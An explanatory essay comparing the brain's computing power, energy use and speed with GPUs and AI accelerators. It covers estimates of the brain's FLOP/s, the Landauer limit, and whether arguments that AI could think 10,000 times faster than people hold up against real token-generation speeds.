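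None of these simulations thinks, however many neurons it has. The cortical model produces irregular spikes at realistic rates but doesn't perform any task. By the standard measures, its activity hardly changes if every synapse in a group has that group's average strength. A copy of the cortex's general layout lacks the individual synapse strengths that an animal acquires through learning, which are most of what makes the cortex useful.

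### Why the best AI runs on GPUs

The leading AI systems have many learned connection strengths, but they run on clocked GPUs and similar chips, using dense arithmetic and no spikes. These systems can write software and prove theorems, so neither spikes nor low frequencies are necessary for those tasks.

It's less clear that they show spikes to be a bad idea. GPUs had a large market in computer games before AI developers adopted them, and programmers have spent many years improving the software. Spiking networks are also harder to train. The usual training method makes small changes to connection strengths and tracks how the output changes, but a small change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron spikes. Researchers have found ways round this, but far less money and experience has still gone into neuromorphic chips than into GPUs. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same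 amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in specialised jobs such as low-power cameras.

GPUs share the brain's parallelism, and AI developers have begun to add sparse activity. Many large language models are now mixtures of experts, which process each token (a word or part of a word) with only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. Each expert is either active or inactive as a whole, so a GPU can still do dense arithmetic within the active ones. The head of SpiNNcloud told The Next Platform that models with more and smaller experts would suit chips like SpiNNaker2 better. If developers build such models, event-driven hardware could become more useful for mainstream AI.

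For now, parallelism is the best supported of the brain's features, since every successful system uses it. Local memory is also well supported, because NorthPole and the Peking chip benefit from it without using spikes. Sparse activity saves energy when the hardware can skip inactive parts, and it doesn't need spikes either. Spikes have proved most useful in small devices that handle one irregular input at a time. Engineers have little reason to copy the brain's low frequency, because BrainScaleS works without it and SpiNNaker2 used twice as much energy when it ran more slowly.

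## How the brain's total computing power compares with a chip's

An H100 has a slower clock than a Pentium 4 but does far more arithmetic, so clock speed is a poor measure of how much work a machine does. Throughput is a fairer first way to compare a chip with fast parts to a brain with a vast number of slow ones.

### A first estimate

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain has 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. It runs on 20 watts, so each event takes 2 picojoules at the lower rate and 20 femtojoules at the higher.

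Measurements of glucose use give a similar figure. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second, or about 13 to 22 femtojoules. The energy per event is the same if a synapse receives one spike a second, and ten times higher if it receives one every ten seconds.

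Researchers have no agreed way to convert synaptic events into floating-point operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and states that the question "has no canonical answer".

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020) asks in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

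He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the brain's signalling. Simple models of a synapse use about 1 FLOP each time a spike arrives, and he allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated. Models of when a neuron fires use between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Each calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning adds an uncertain amount, but many of the processes involved are slow, so he expects it to fit within the same range.

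This estimate depends heavily on the neuron model. If every neuron needed the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Spieler and colleagues matched that network with a model that has about a thousandth as many parameters. If the arithmetic shrank in proportion, the total would fall to about 10¹⁸. Leaving out the cerebellum, where most neurons are far simpler than the cell in these studies, would lower it to roughly 2 × 10¹⁷, just above the top of Carlsmith's range.

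Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger. Neurons are noisy and many carry overlapping information, so a computer may not have to imitate each one. Counting low-level events can also greatly overstate a machine's useful computing power. Counting one event per clock tick for each of an H100's transistors gives 1.6 × 10²⁰ events a second, over two million times the FLOP/s its standard units deliver.

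The functional method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. It does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

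Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, fully matching human recognition takes 100 times as much, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

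The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts can power only a limited number of operations per second. The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves no more information than a V100 GPU, which suggests that it computes no more either.

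| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit, if each operation erases one bit | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Limit, with today's multiplying circuits | at most 10¹⁹ |
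| Communication, compared with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. He also warned that the way he found them may have favoured people who lean towards low figures.

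### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

The supercomputer estimate comes from *Brain performance in TEPS* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The estimate uses a test that measures traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the test, a computer builds a huge random network of points and links, picks 64 starting points, and follows the links outwards from each. The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can fetch scattered data and pass messages.

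AI Impacts estimates the brain's speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one edge traversed. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best computer of 2014 by this measure, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the brain was between slightly slower and 28 times as fast. The Fugaku supercomputer has since passed 10¹⁴ TEPS, well within the brain's estimated range.

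The brain's score is another count of synaptic events, with slightly different inputs, so it isn't independent evidence about the brain. The score does allow a comparison with computers on communication, which often limits computers more than arithmetic does. The test matches the brain only roughly, because a point in the test has 32 links on average and a neuron has thousands, though the brain's links are mostly short and should be easier to follow.

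AI Impacts converted its TEPS estimate for the brain into FLOP/s using the ratio it found in eight top supercomputers, about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. This step is the weakest because the ratio may not apply to brains. It probably reflects the priorities of supercomputer designers, who have long competed on arithmetic scores.

### A 2026 chip beside the brain

Nvidia's Rubin chip had begun shipping by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives the chip's peak speed for running AI models as 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and its maximum power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting, so each operation uses about 36 to 46 femtojoules. That speed is 50 times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain.

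Rubin reaches this speed with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. The H100's standard units use 32-bit numbers, and each operation takes about 10 picojoules, over 200 times as much energy as one of Rubin's. Four-bit arithmetic is a reasonable match for synapses, which aren't very precise either. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites a study by Bartol and colleagues that found about 26 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 4.7 bits (the paper misprints this as 4.7 states).

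The brain clearly uses less energy per operation than a chip if each synaptic event counts as 100 FLOP, the most Carlsmith allows, but its advantage is unclear if each event counts as one FLOP.

The comparison favours the brain much more when memory limits the chip's speed. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, or 44 trillion 4-bit weights. When the chip generates text for a single user, it uses each weight only once each time it is read from memory, so the arithmetic units run at less than 0.2% of their peak. At full power, the chip would use 41 to 52 picojoules per weight, though it would draw less power with its arithmetic units mostly idle.

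A brain also stores far more than a chip. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic strengths take up 59 to 590 terabytes at 4.7 bits each. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing all the synaptic strengths would take about 200 to 2,000 chips.

| Basis of comparison | Brain | Rubin | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synaptic event = 1 FLOP, arithmetic only | 20 fJ to 2 pJ | 36 to 46 fJ | between brain by 2 times and chip by 56 times |
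| One synaptic event = 100 FLOP, arithmetic only | 0.2 to 20 fJ per FLOP | 36 to 46 fJ per FLOP | brain by 2 to 230 times |
| One synaptic event = one weight read from memory and used once | 20 fJ to 2 pJ | up to 41 to 52 pJ | brain by up to 20 to 2,600 times |
| Fast memory for as many strengths as the brain has synapses | 20 W | 0.4 to 4.7 MW | brain by 18,000 to 235,000 times |

The last row matters only if a machine needs as many weights as a brain has synapses. That seems doubtful, since DeepSeek-V3 has at least 150 times fewer. The third row is the most relevant for a model that works for one person at a time, and it shows the brain probably still ahead by a factor of tens or more. The brain may have no lead for bulk work in a data centre, where many users share each reading of the weights.

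These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which typically add 10 to 50% to a data centre's energy use. The brain also depends on the rest of the body, as blood brings it fuel and carries away heat. A resting body uses about 100 watts in total, five times as much as the brain alone. Including the data centre's overheads and the whole body would therefore reduce the brain's lead by a factor of three or four.

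The power a computer would need to match the brain depends heavily on how many operations per second the brain is assumed to perform. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the power of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, close to humanity's total power consumption. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated that this figure implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than almost anyone had proposed, because the world's computers then averaged about 25 nanojoules per operation. Sandberg remarks that this kind of calculation "will give you any answer you want". If the brain is instead assumed to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, a computer running at Rubin's peak efficiency would need under 50 watts.

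### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), notes from Carlsmith's conversations with a physicist, gives the rule, which Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit takes at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

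The limit exists because erasing a bit leaves it in the same state whether it started as a 0 or a 1. The laws of physics conserve information, so the information about its earlier state has to pass into the surroundings as heat. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), most statistical physicists regard such reversible computing as a non-starter.

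A synaptic event uses between 7 million and 700 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, similarly found that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the lowest possible energy per bit. An operation on a Rubin chip uses 12 to 15 million times the minimum, so neither brains nor chips are close to the limit if each operation erases only one bit.

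The answer changes if an operation erases more. Sandberg tried two ways of counting and got wildly different results. In one model of a neural network, each spike loses about 1 bit of information about the network's past. A brain with 10¹¹ spikes a second would then be about 11 orders of magnitude above the limit. But a detailed simulation of the electrical currents at one synapse takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. If the synapse really does that much work, and each operation erases one bit, it uses only about 17 times the minimum. (Sandberg's value for the limit is too low. The correct value gives 7 times.)

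### Cannell's case and his critics

Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain performs nearly as well as any practical 10-watt computer could. A reader offered a reward for checking the claim, and the discussion in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* covers the main disputes.

Cannell argues that a reliable computer has to use much more energy than Landauer's minimum, kT ln 2. An energy barrier between 0 and 1 keeps a bit in its state, but heat can push the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. If E is only kT ln 2, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. Reducing errors to one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times the minimum.

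Wires use energy too. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiny cells, each of which copies a bit from its neighbour and erases its old one, so the energy needed to send a bit grows with distance. He also argues that a synapse does much more than pass on a bit, because it stores a strength, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength and adjusts the strength as the brain learns.

If each reliable erasure takes 50 times the limit, 20 femtojoules is enough for about 130,000 erasures. The disagreement is about whether one synaptic event needs that many. Critics of the wire model point out that the charge for a single bit can spread along the whole wire, which might take far less energy than passing the bit from cell to cell.

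Another critic asked how the brain could be near any limit when a spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and lets in thousands of ions, which the cells must then pump back. Cannell replied that an analogue signal needs many particles to be precise. In principle, 10,000 molecules acting independently can represent a quantity to within about 1%, or between 6 and 7 bits. But Lennie's energy budget assumes that half of all synapses release nothing when a spike arrives. A signal that fails so often can't be that precise, so Cannell's reply explains only part of the apparent waste.

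Wolpert, one of the physicists Carlsmith consulted, presumed that evolution has made the brain highly efficient, because the brain uses so much of the body's energy. But he said that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, so they can't even state the problem precisely. Several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits the brain could erase per second. If they are right, the limit method gives a safe upper bound, but that doesn't show how efficient the brain is.

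Cannell takes his conclusion as evidence against forecasts of sudden, enormous gains in AI efficiency. One commenter replied that efficiency hardly matters. Even if an AI as capable as a person used 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Cannell answered that the world's entire power supply, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such AIs.

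### The claim of 79% efficiency

In 2026 two researchers in Nanjing made the much bolder claim, in *National Science Review*, that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, an efficiency of 79%. That figure depends on a theoretical estimate of how much the brain can store, though Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* presented it as a finding about how the brain works.

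Ma and Guo (2025) set out the calculation in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, an earlier version of the paper. They treat the brain as nested groups of neurons and count the patterns of activity that the groups could hold, which gives a capacity of 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. They then assume that the brain works through this entire store every 50 milliseconds, using 192 bits per operation, which gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If each operation erases 128 bits, the minimum power is 2.37 watts. This is 79% of the 3 watts that they take to be the brain's actual power for computing and communication.

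The storage figure assumes that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, far shorter than any interval anyone has measured. Real spikes are precise to about a millisecond, 10⁴⁰ times longer. Ma and Guo's own conservative estimate of storage, 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, would reduce the efficiency to about 0.09%. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would reduce it to 0.013%.

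Ma and Guo treat the closeness of 2.37 to 3 watts as support for their model, but it is weak evidence because a storage estimate only 30% higher would have given an impossible efficiency of more than 100%. They also say that chips exceed the limit by a factor of a billion, but they appear to count only one erased bit per chip operation. If each chip operation also erased 128 bits, the gaming GPU in their comparison would exceed the limit by a factor of about 14 million.

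### What throughput leaves out

Two machines with equal throughput can differ greatly in what they can do. Sandberg gives the example of adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain has at least 3.6 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events in that hour, while the computer needs 999 additions. People do arithmetic very indirectly, through general-purpose thought.

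Learning matters as much as the algorithm. A neural network with random weights does as many FLOP/s as the same network after training, but its output is useless. Training also takes much more computation than running the trained network. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it uses to classify a picture.

### Data and energy for an upbringing

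*Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) puts the energy for training a leading language model at 1,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in six years. Models have since grown much larger. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each H100 chip drew 700 watts and sustained 400 trillion FLOP/s, the chips used about 18 gigawatt-hours, or 5,000 times as much as a brain uses in 20 years.

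If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10²³ operations in those 20 years. On that assumption, the model needed nearly 60 times as many operations and used nearly 90 times as much energy for each. Newer chips are reducing the energy per operation. The number of operations needed depends on how much a learner learns from each operation and each piece of data. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) also conclude that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than AI, and look for biological principles that could explain it.

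By simple counts, people appear far more data-efficient than AI models. Llama 3 trained on 150,000 tokens for every word a 13-year-old has encountered. The gap is smaller in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games. That is about 90 times as many as the roughly 55,000 a professional would play at five games a day for 30 years.

But a child takes in much more than words. At the 10⁷ bits per second that Xie and Alanwar cite for the optic nerve, one eye sends about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits to the brain during 13 years of waking life. Llama 3's training text comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 17 bits per token, so by this measure the child receives about ten times as much data. But much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak well, so vision can't explain most of the child's advantage in language.

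Evolution also gives children a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. But it can supply a good learning method and a rough wiring plan, which evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. An artificial network that starts with random weights has to learn more from its data, though its designers also build in some useful structure.

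A large language model also learns more than any person does, including dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming. Sandberg cites an old estimate that people retain only about a gigabit over a lifetime. Once trained, a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so comparing its whole training with an adult learning one new skill overstates what the model needs to learn a new task.

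Sandberg points out that by 2016 AI could learn some things faster than children. A network learned to recognise objects in a week, and another program learned to complete analogies in 85 minutes. But the analogy program needed 1.6 billion snippets of text. It learned quickly because computers can process examples very fast, though it used data far less efficiently than a child does.

A fairer test is to train a model on what one child experiences. Models trained on transcripts of children's lives still fall short of children, which supports the view that people learn more from the same amount of data. But unlike a child, those models couldn't ask questions or try things out to get the information they lacked.

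## Whether clock speed tells us how fast an AI thinks

The throughput of a brain or a chip doesn't show how long it takes to finish a thought. Several writers on AI risk have tried to estimate this time from the gap between chips' clock rates and neurons' firing rates, and they conclude that an AI could think thousands of times faster than a person.

### The 10,000-times argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument from clock speed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 Hz and the clock rate of a processor at about 2 GHz, which is about ten million times as fast. He also imagined a software copy of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

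Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turned the gap into an estimate in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, they write, while even unusually fast neurons spike only about a hundred times. They allow 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, which gives

10⁹ ticks per second ÷ (1,000 ticks per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000.

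At that speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes. The conclusion depends on several separate premises:

- A chip takes about a billion steps a second, and a neuron takes about a hundred.
- A chip can do in 1,000 successive steps what a neuron does between one spike and the next.
- The machine has enough circuits to do this for all the neurons at the same time.
- Signals between the circuits arrive quickly enough not to hold up the calculation.
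- The AI reaches a thought of the same quality in about as many steps as a person does.

The rates are roughly right. Replacing 100 Hz with the 338 Hz that human fast-spiking cells can reach would lower the answer to about 3,000.

The allowance of 1,000 ticks is also reasonable if it means steps in sequence. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 logic gates with four transistors each, so imitating a neuron surely takes far more than 1,000 switching events. But many of those events happen at the same time, and a multiplication takes about eight ticks. Some critics of the book object that a spike represents much more computation than 1,000 operations. They are counting total work, which determines how much hardware the machine needs but not, given enough hardware, how long each step takes.

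The hardware required would be large but not absurd. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, running at 10,000 times that speed takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 200 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at their peak. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. A brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second would have 10¹⁸ at the higher speed, and reading a 4-bit synaptic strength for each event would occupy about 23,000 Rubin chips, which could draw more than 40 megawatts.

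Communication would be harder still. A neuron that spikes 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds per step. In a machine running 10,000 times faster, each step would last 1 microsecond, and sending a message between two servers would take half of that time. BrainScaleS reaches this speed, but only with small networks on a single wafer.

The last premise is the weakest. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which don't copy the brain neuron by neuron, so they may not need the same number of steps as the brain.

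### From a clock tick to a token

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the model passes a list of numbers through many layers, multiplying it by large tables of weights at each one. The AI researcher Ege Erdil worked out how long this takes on Nvidia's A100. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, started from the chip's clock rate of 1.41 GHz and added up the delays:

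| Step | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One clock tick | 0.7 ns | 1 |
| Read from the nearest cache | 21 ns | 30 |
| Read from the next cache | 140 to 250 ns | 200 to 350 |
| Fastest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs | 6,300 |
| Matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 µs | 140,000 |
| One token, with 200 multiplications in sequence | 20 ms | 28 million |

Even a tiny multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, because the chip has to start the program, fetch the numbers and store the results. One large enough to come close to the chip's advertised FLOP/s takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model had about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, all done in sequence. At 100 microseconds per multiplication, that takes about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

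The brain also has a chain of delays, but with far fewer steps. A spoken word takes about 0.4 seconds, which is 40 neural steps of 10 milliseconds. At three-quarters of a word per token, the A100 needed nearly 38 million clock ticks per word. Its clock was 14 million times faster than a neuron firing at 100 Hz, yet it produced words only about 15 times faster than a person speaks.

By Erdil's figures, if each of the 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. The limit of 50 tokens a second came from using the chip efficiently, and a company willing to leave most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle could in principle go much faster.

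Erdil preferred to compare throughput. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, the brain has enough capacity for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded from this that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

That conclusion doesn't account for the fact that the model's 200 multiplications depend on one another and must be done in sequence. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take a brain 2 seconds, however many neurons it has. A brain running the model could therefore write half a token a second, and would reach 1,000 tokens a second only by working on 2,000 texts at once. Erdil was right that clock speed is a bad measure of thinking speed, but total FLOP/s is a bad measure of it too.

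### How fast models run in late 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. By early 2025 Cerebras, which makes chips from whole silicon wafers, had run the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 969 tokens a second. In August 2026 it began serving GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, in a mode called Ultrafast. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), this is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service.

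Ordinary GPUs now run models faster too. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, runs up to 8 times faster than standard on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and credits software improvements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and offers its Ultrafast mode to subscribers on a $500 plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

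The table compares some of these speeds with speech at 150 words a minute and reading at 238, again assuming three-quarters of a word per token:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Times human speech | Times human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for an A100, 2024 | 50 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | 84 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast, on Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
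| Kimi K2.6, on Cerebras | 981 | 290 | 185 |
| Gemma 4 31B, on Groq's LPX | up to 3,431 | 1,030 | 650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the median on live traffic through Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Users there waited 1.1 seconds for the first token. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, 6.7 times faster than the best GPU-based service and 23 times faster than the median provider. The Groq figure comes from *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) and is for a much smaller model, with 31 billion weights.

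Counting words doesn't quite measure thought, because models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and people think mostly in silence before they speak. Counting steps is another way to compare them. If GPT-5.6 Sol needs 200 multiplications per token, it does 150,000 a second in Ultrafast mode, or 1,500 times the brain's 100 steps a second. Each multiplication then takes about 6,700 ticks of a 1 GHz clock. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000 ticks, so on this measure their estimate of AI speed was about seven times too high for one of the fastest services running a leading model.

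### What dedicated hardware could do

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that a chip could avoid most of these delays if every weight had its own multiplier, much as every connection in the brain has its own synapse.

The engineer calculates that an H100 has about 560,000 multipliers for 16-bit numbers. A model with 175 billion weights would therefore need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s to give each weight its own multiplier. The true number of H100s is about twice that, because the calculation uses a peak speed that Nvidia quotes for models with half their weights set to zero. With that much silicon, each layer could finish in a few clock ticks, and the machine might run a million times faster than a brain.

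Erdil answered that the speed of light would be an obstacle. A machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, as many as the highest estimate of the brain's synapses, would cover about 2 square kilometres, and a single clock could not synchronise it at more than about 300 kilohertz. The engineer pointed out that such a machine would consist of many chips with separate clocks. Even so, if the machine had 100 layers side by side, each would be about 140 metres wide, and light would take 47 microseconds to cross them all. That would limit the machine to about 20,000 tokens a second, which is roughly 6,000 times the speed of speech but far less than a million times.

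The engineer didn't expect anyone to build this, because a slower machine that shares its circuits earns much more from the same silicon. But a small version now exists. *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) describes a chip that the Canadian startup Taalas built for a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At 17,000 tokens per second, a token takes 59 microseconds, or 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. If each layer needs two multiplications in sequence and the clock runs at 1 GHz, each multiplication would take about 900 ticks, very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for a spike.

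So the arithmetic of the 10,000-times argument can hold for a real chip, but that chip doesn't produce human-quality thought. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with only 8 billion weights, which Taalas reduced to between 3 and 6 bits each to save space. Running a different model requires making a new chip.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how much faster AI models could write programs, lists about ten ways to cut delays. These include hardwiring the weights, raising the clock rate with heavier cooling, merging several layers into one wide layer, and designing a programming language that needs fewer tokens. The essay's estimate that all of them together could cut the time to write one program from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10 is a guess, because nobody has yet combined them. Most of them leave the clock rate unchanged and shorten the chain of steps, which tends to lower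 quality somewhat. For example, a model with fewer layers is faster mainly because it does less computation.

### The argument from heat

Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares think comparing frequencies is useful shorthand for comparing power density. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that comes to 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a brain. The chip's power density is therefore 50,000 to 100,000 times the brain's. Raising the clock rate is a common way to use more power in the same space, so the defenders expect that if a computer could run the brain's computations at all, it could run them thousands of times faster.

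But the ratio depends heavily on how much of the surrounding hardware is counted. A chip at 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre needs a heat sink, fans or pumped liquid, which its volume excludes, while the brain's volume includes the blood vessels that cool it. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and takes up about 150 litres, or 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, which is only about four times the brain's power density.

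Extra power does not automatically become extra speed. Since the end of Dennard scaling, engineers have used most of it to run more circuits rather than to run each circuit faster. The brain is also slow partly because slowness is efficient. With only 20 watts, it gets more done by spreading power thinly over a huge memory than it would by running a small memory fast.

A simpler argument from power is more convincing. If a machine used as much energy per synaptic event as a brain, running 10,000 times faster would take 200 kilowatts. A person couldn't eat enough to supply that, or survive the heat, but a data centre can supply it to one or two racks of servers. Brains had to evolve to run on little energy, but a company can buy far more if a fast answer is worth the price.

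### One user or many

Companies usually run their models well below top speed, because a chip that answers one person as fast as possible wastes most of its capacity. A chip that serves many people at once can use each reading of the model's weights for all of them. But it also has to store and read a record of each conversation, so every extra user slows the others down a little.

Take a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, or 50 gigabytes, on one Rubin chip that reads 22 terabytes a second, and suppose that each conversation takes up half a gigabyte. If memory is the only limit, the speeds are:

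| Users at once | Data read for each round of tokens | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 GB | 2.3 ms | 440 | 440 |
| 100 | 100 GB | 4.5 ms | 220 | 22,000 |
| 400 | 250 GB | 11.4 ms | 88 | 35,000 |

Going from 400 users to one makes each answer five times as fast and cuts the total output by a factor of 80.

Splitting the model among several chips can cut the delay further, since each chip reads only its own share of the weights. But the chips then have to exchange results throughout the calculation. With ten chips, reading takes 0.23 milliseconds. If there are 200 exchanges and each takes 2 microseconds, they add 0.4 milliseconds. The single user then gets about 1,600 tokens a second, which is less than four times as many as before, with ten times the hardware. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*,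 Li (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI now rates chips for running models by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their FLOP/s.

Cerebras reduces the time spent reading weights by keeping them on the same silicon that does the arithmetic. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives each wafer's memory as 44 gigabytes. Tokens pass from wafer to wafer as they move through the model's layers. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights, about the size of Kimi K2.6, would need 12 wafers. Much like the brain, this design places memory beside computation, but its speed requires committing a lot of expensive silicon to one model.

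The prices are lower than the 80-fold loss might suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same model at $40 in Fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra also costs twice as much in its Fast mode. At these prices, a moderate increase in speed is a good deal for anyone whose time is expensive.

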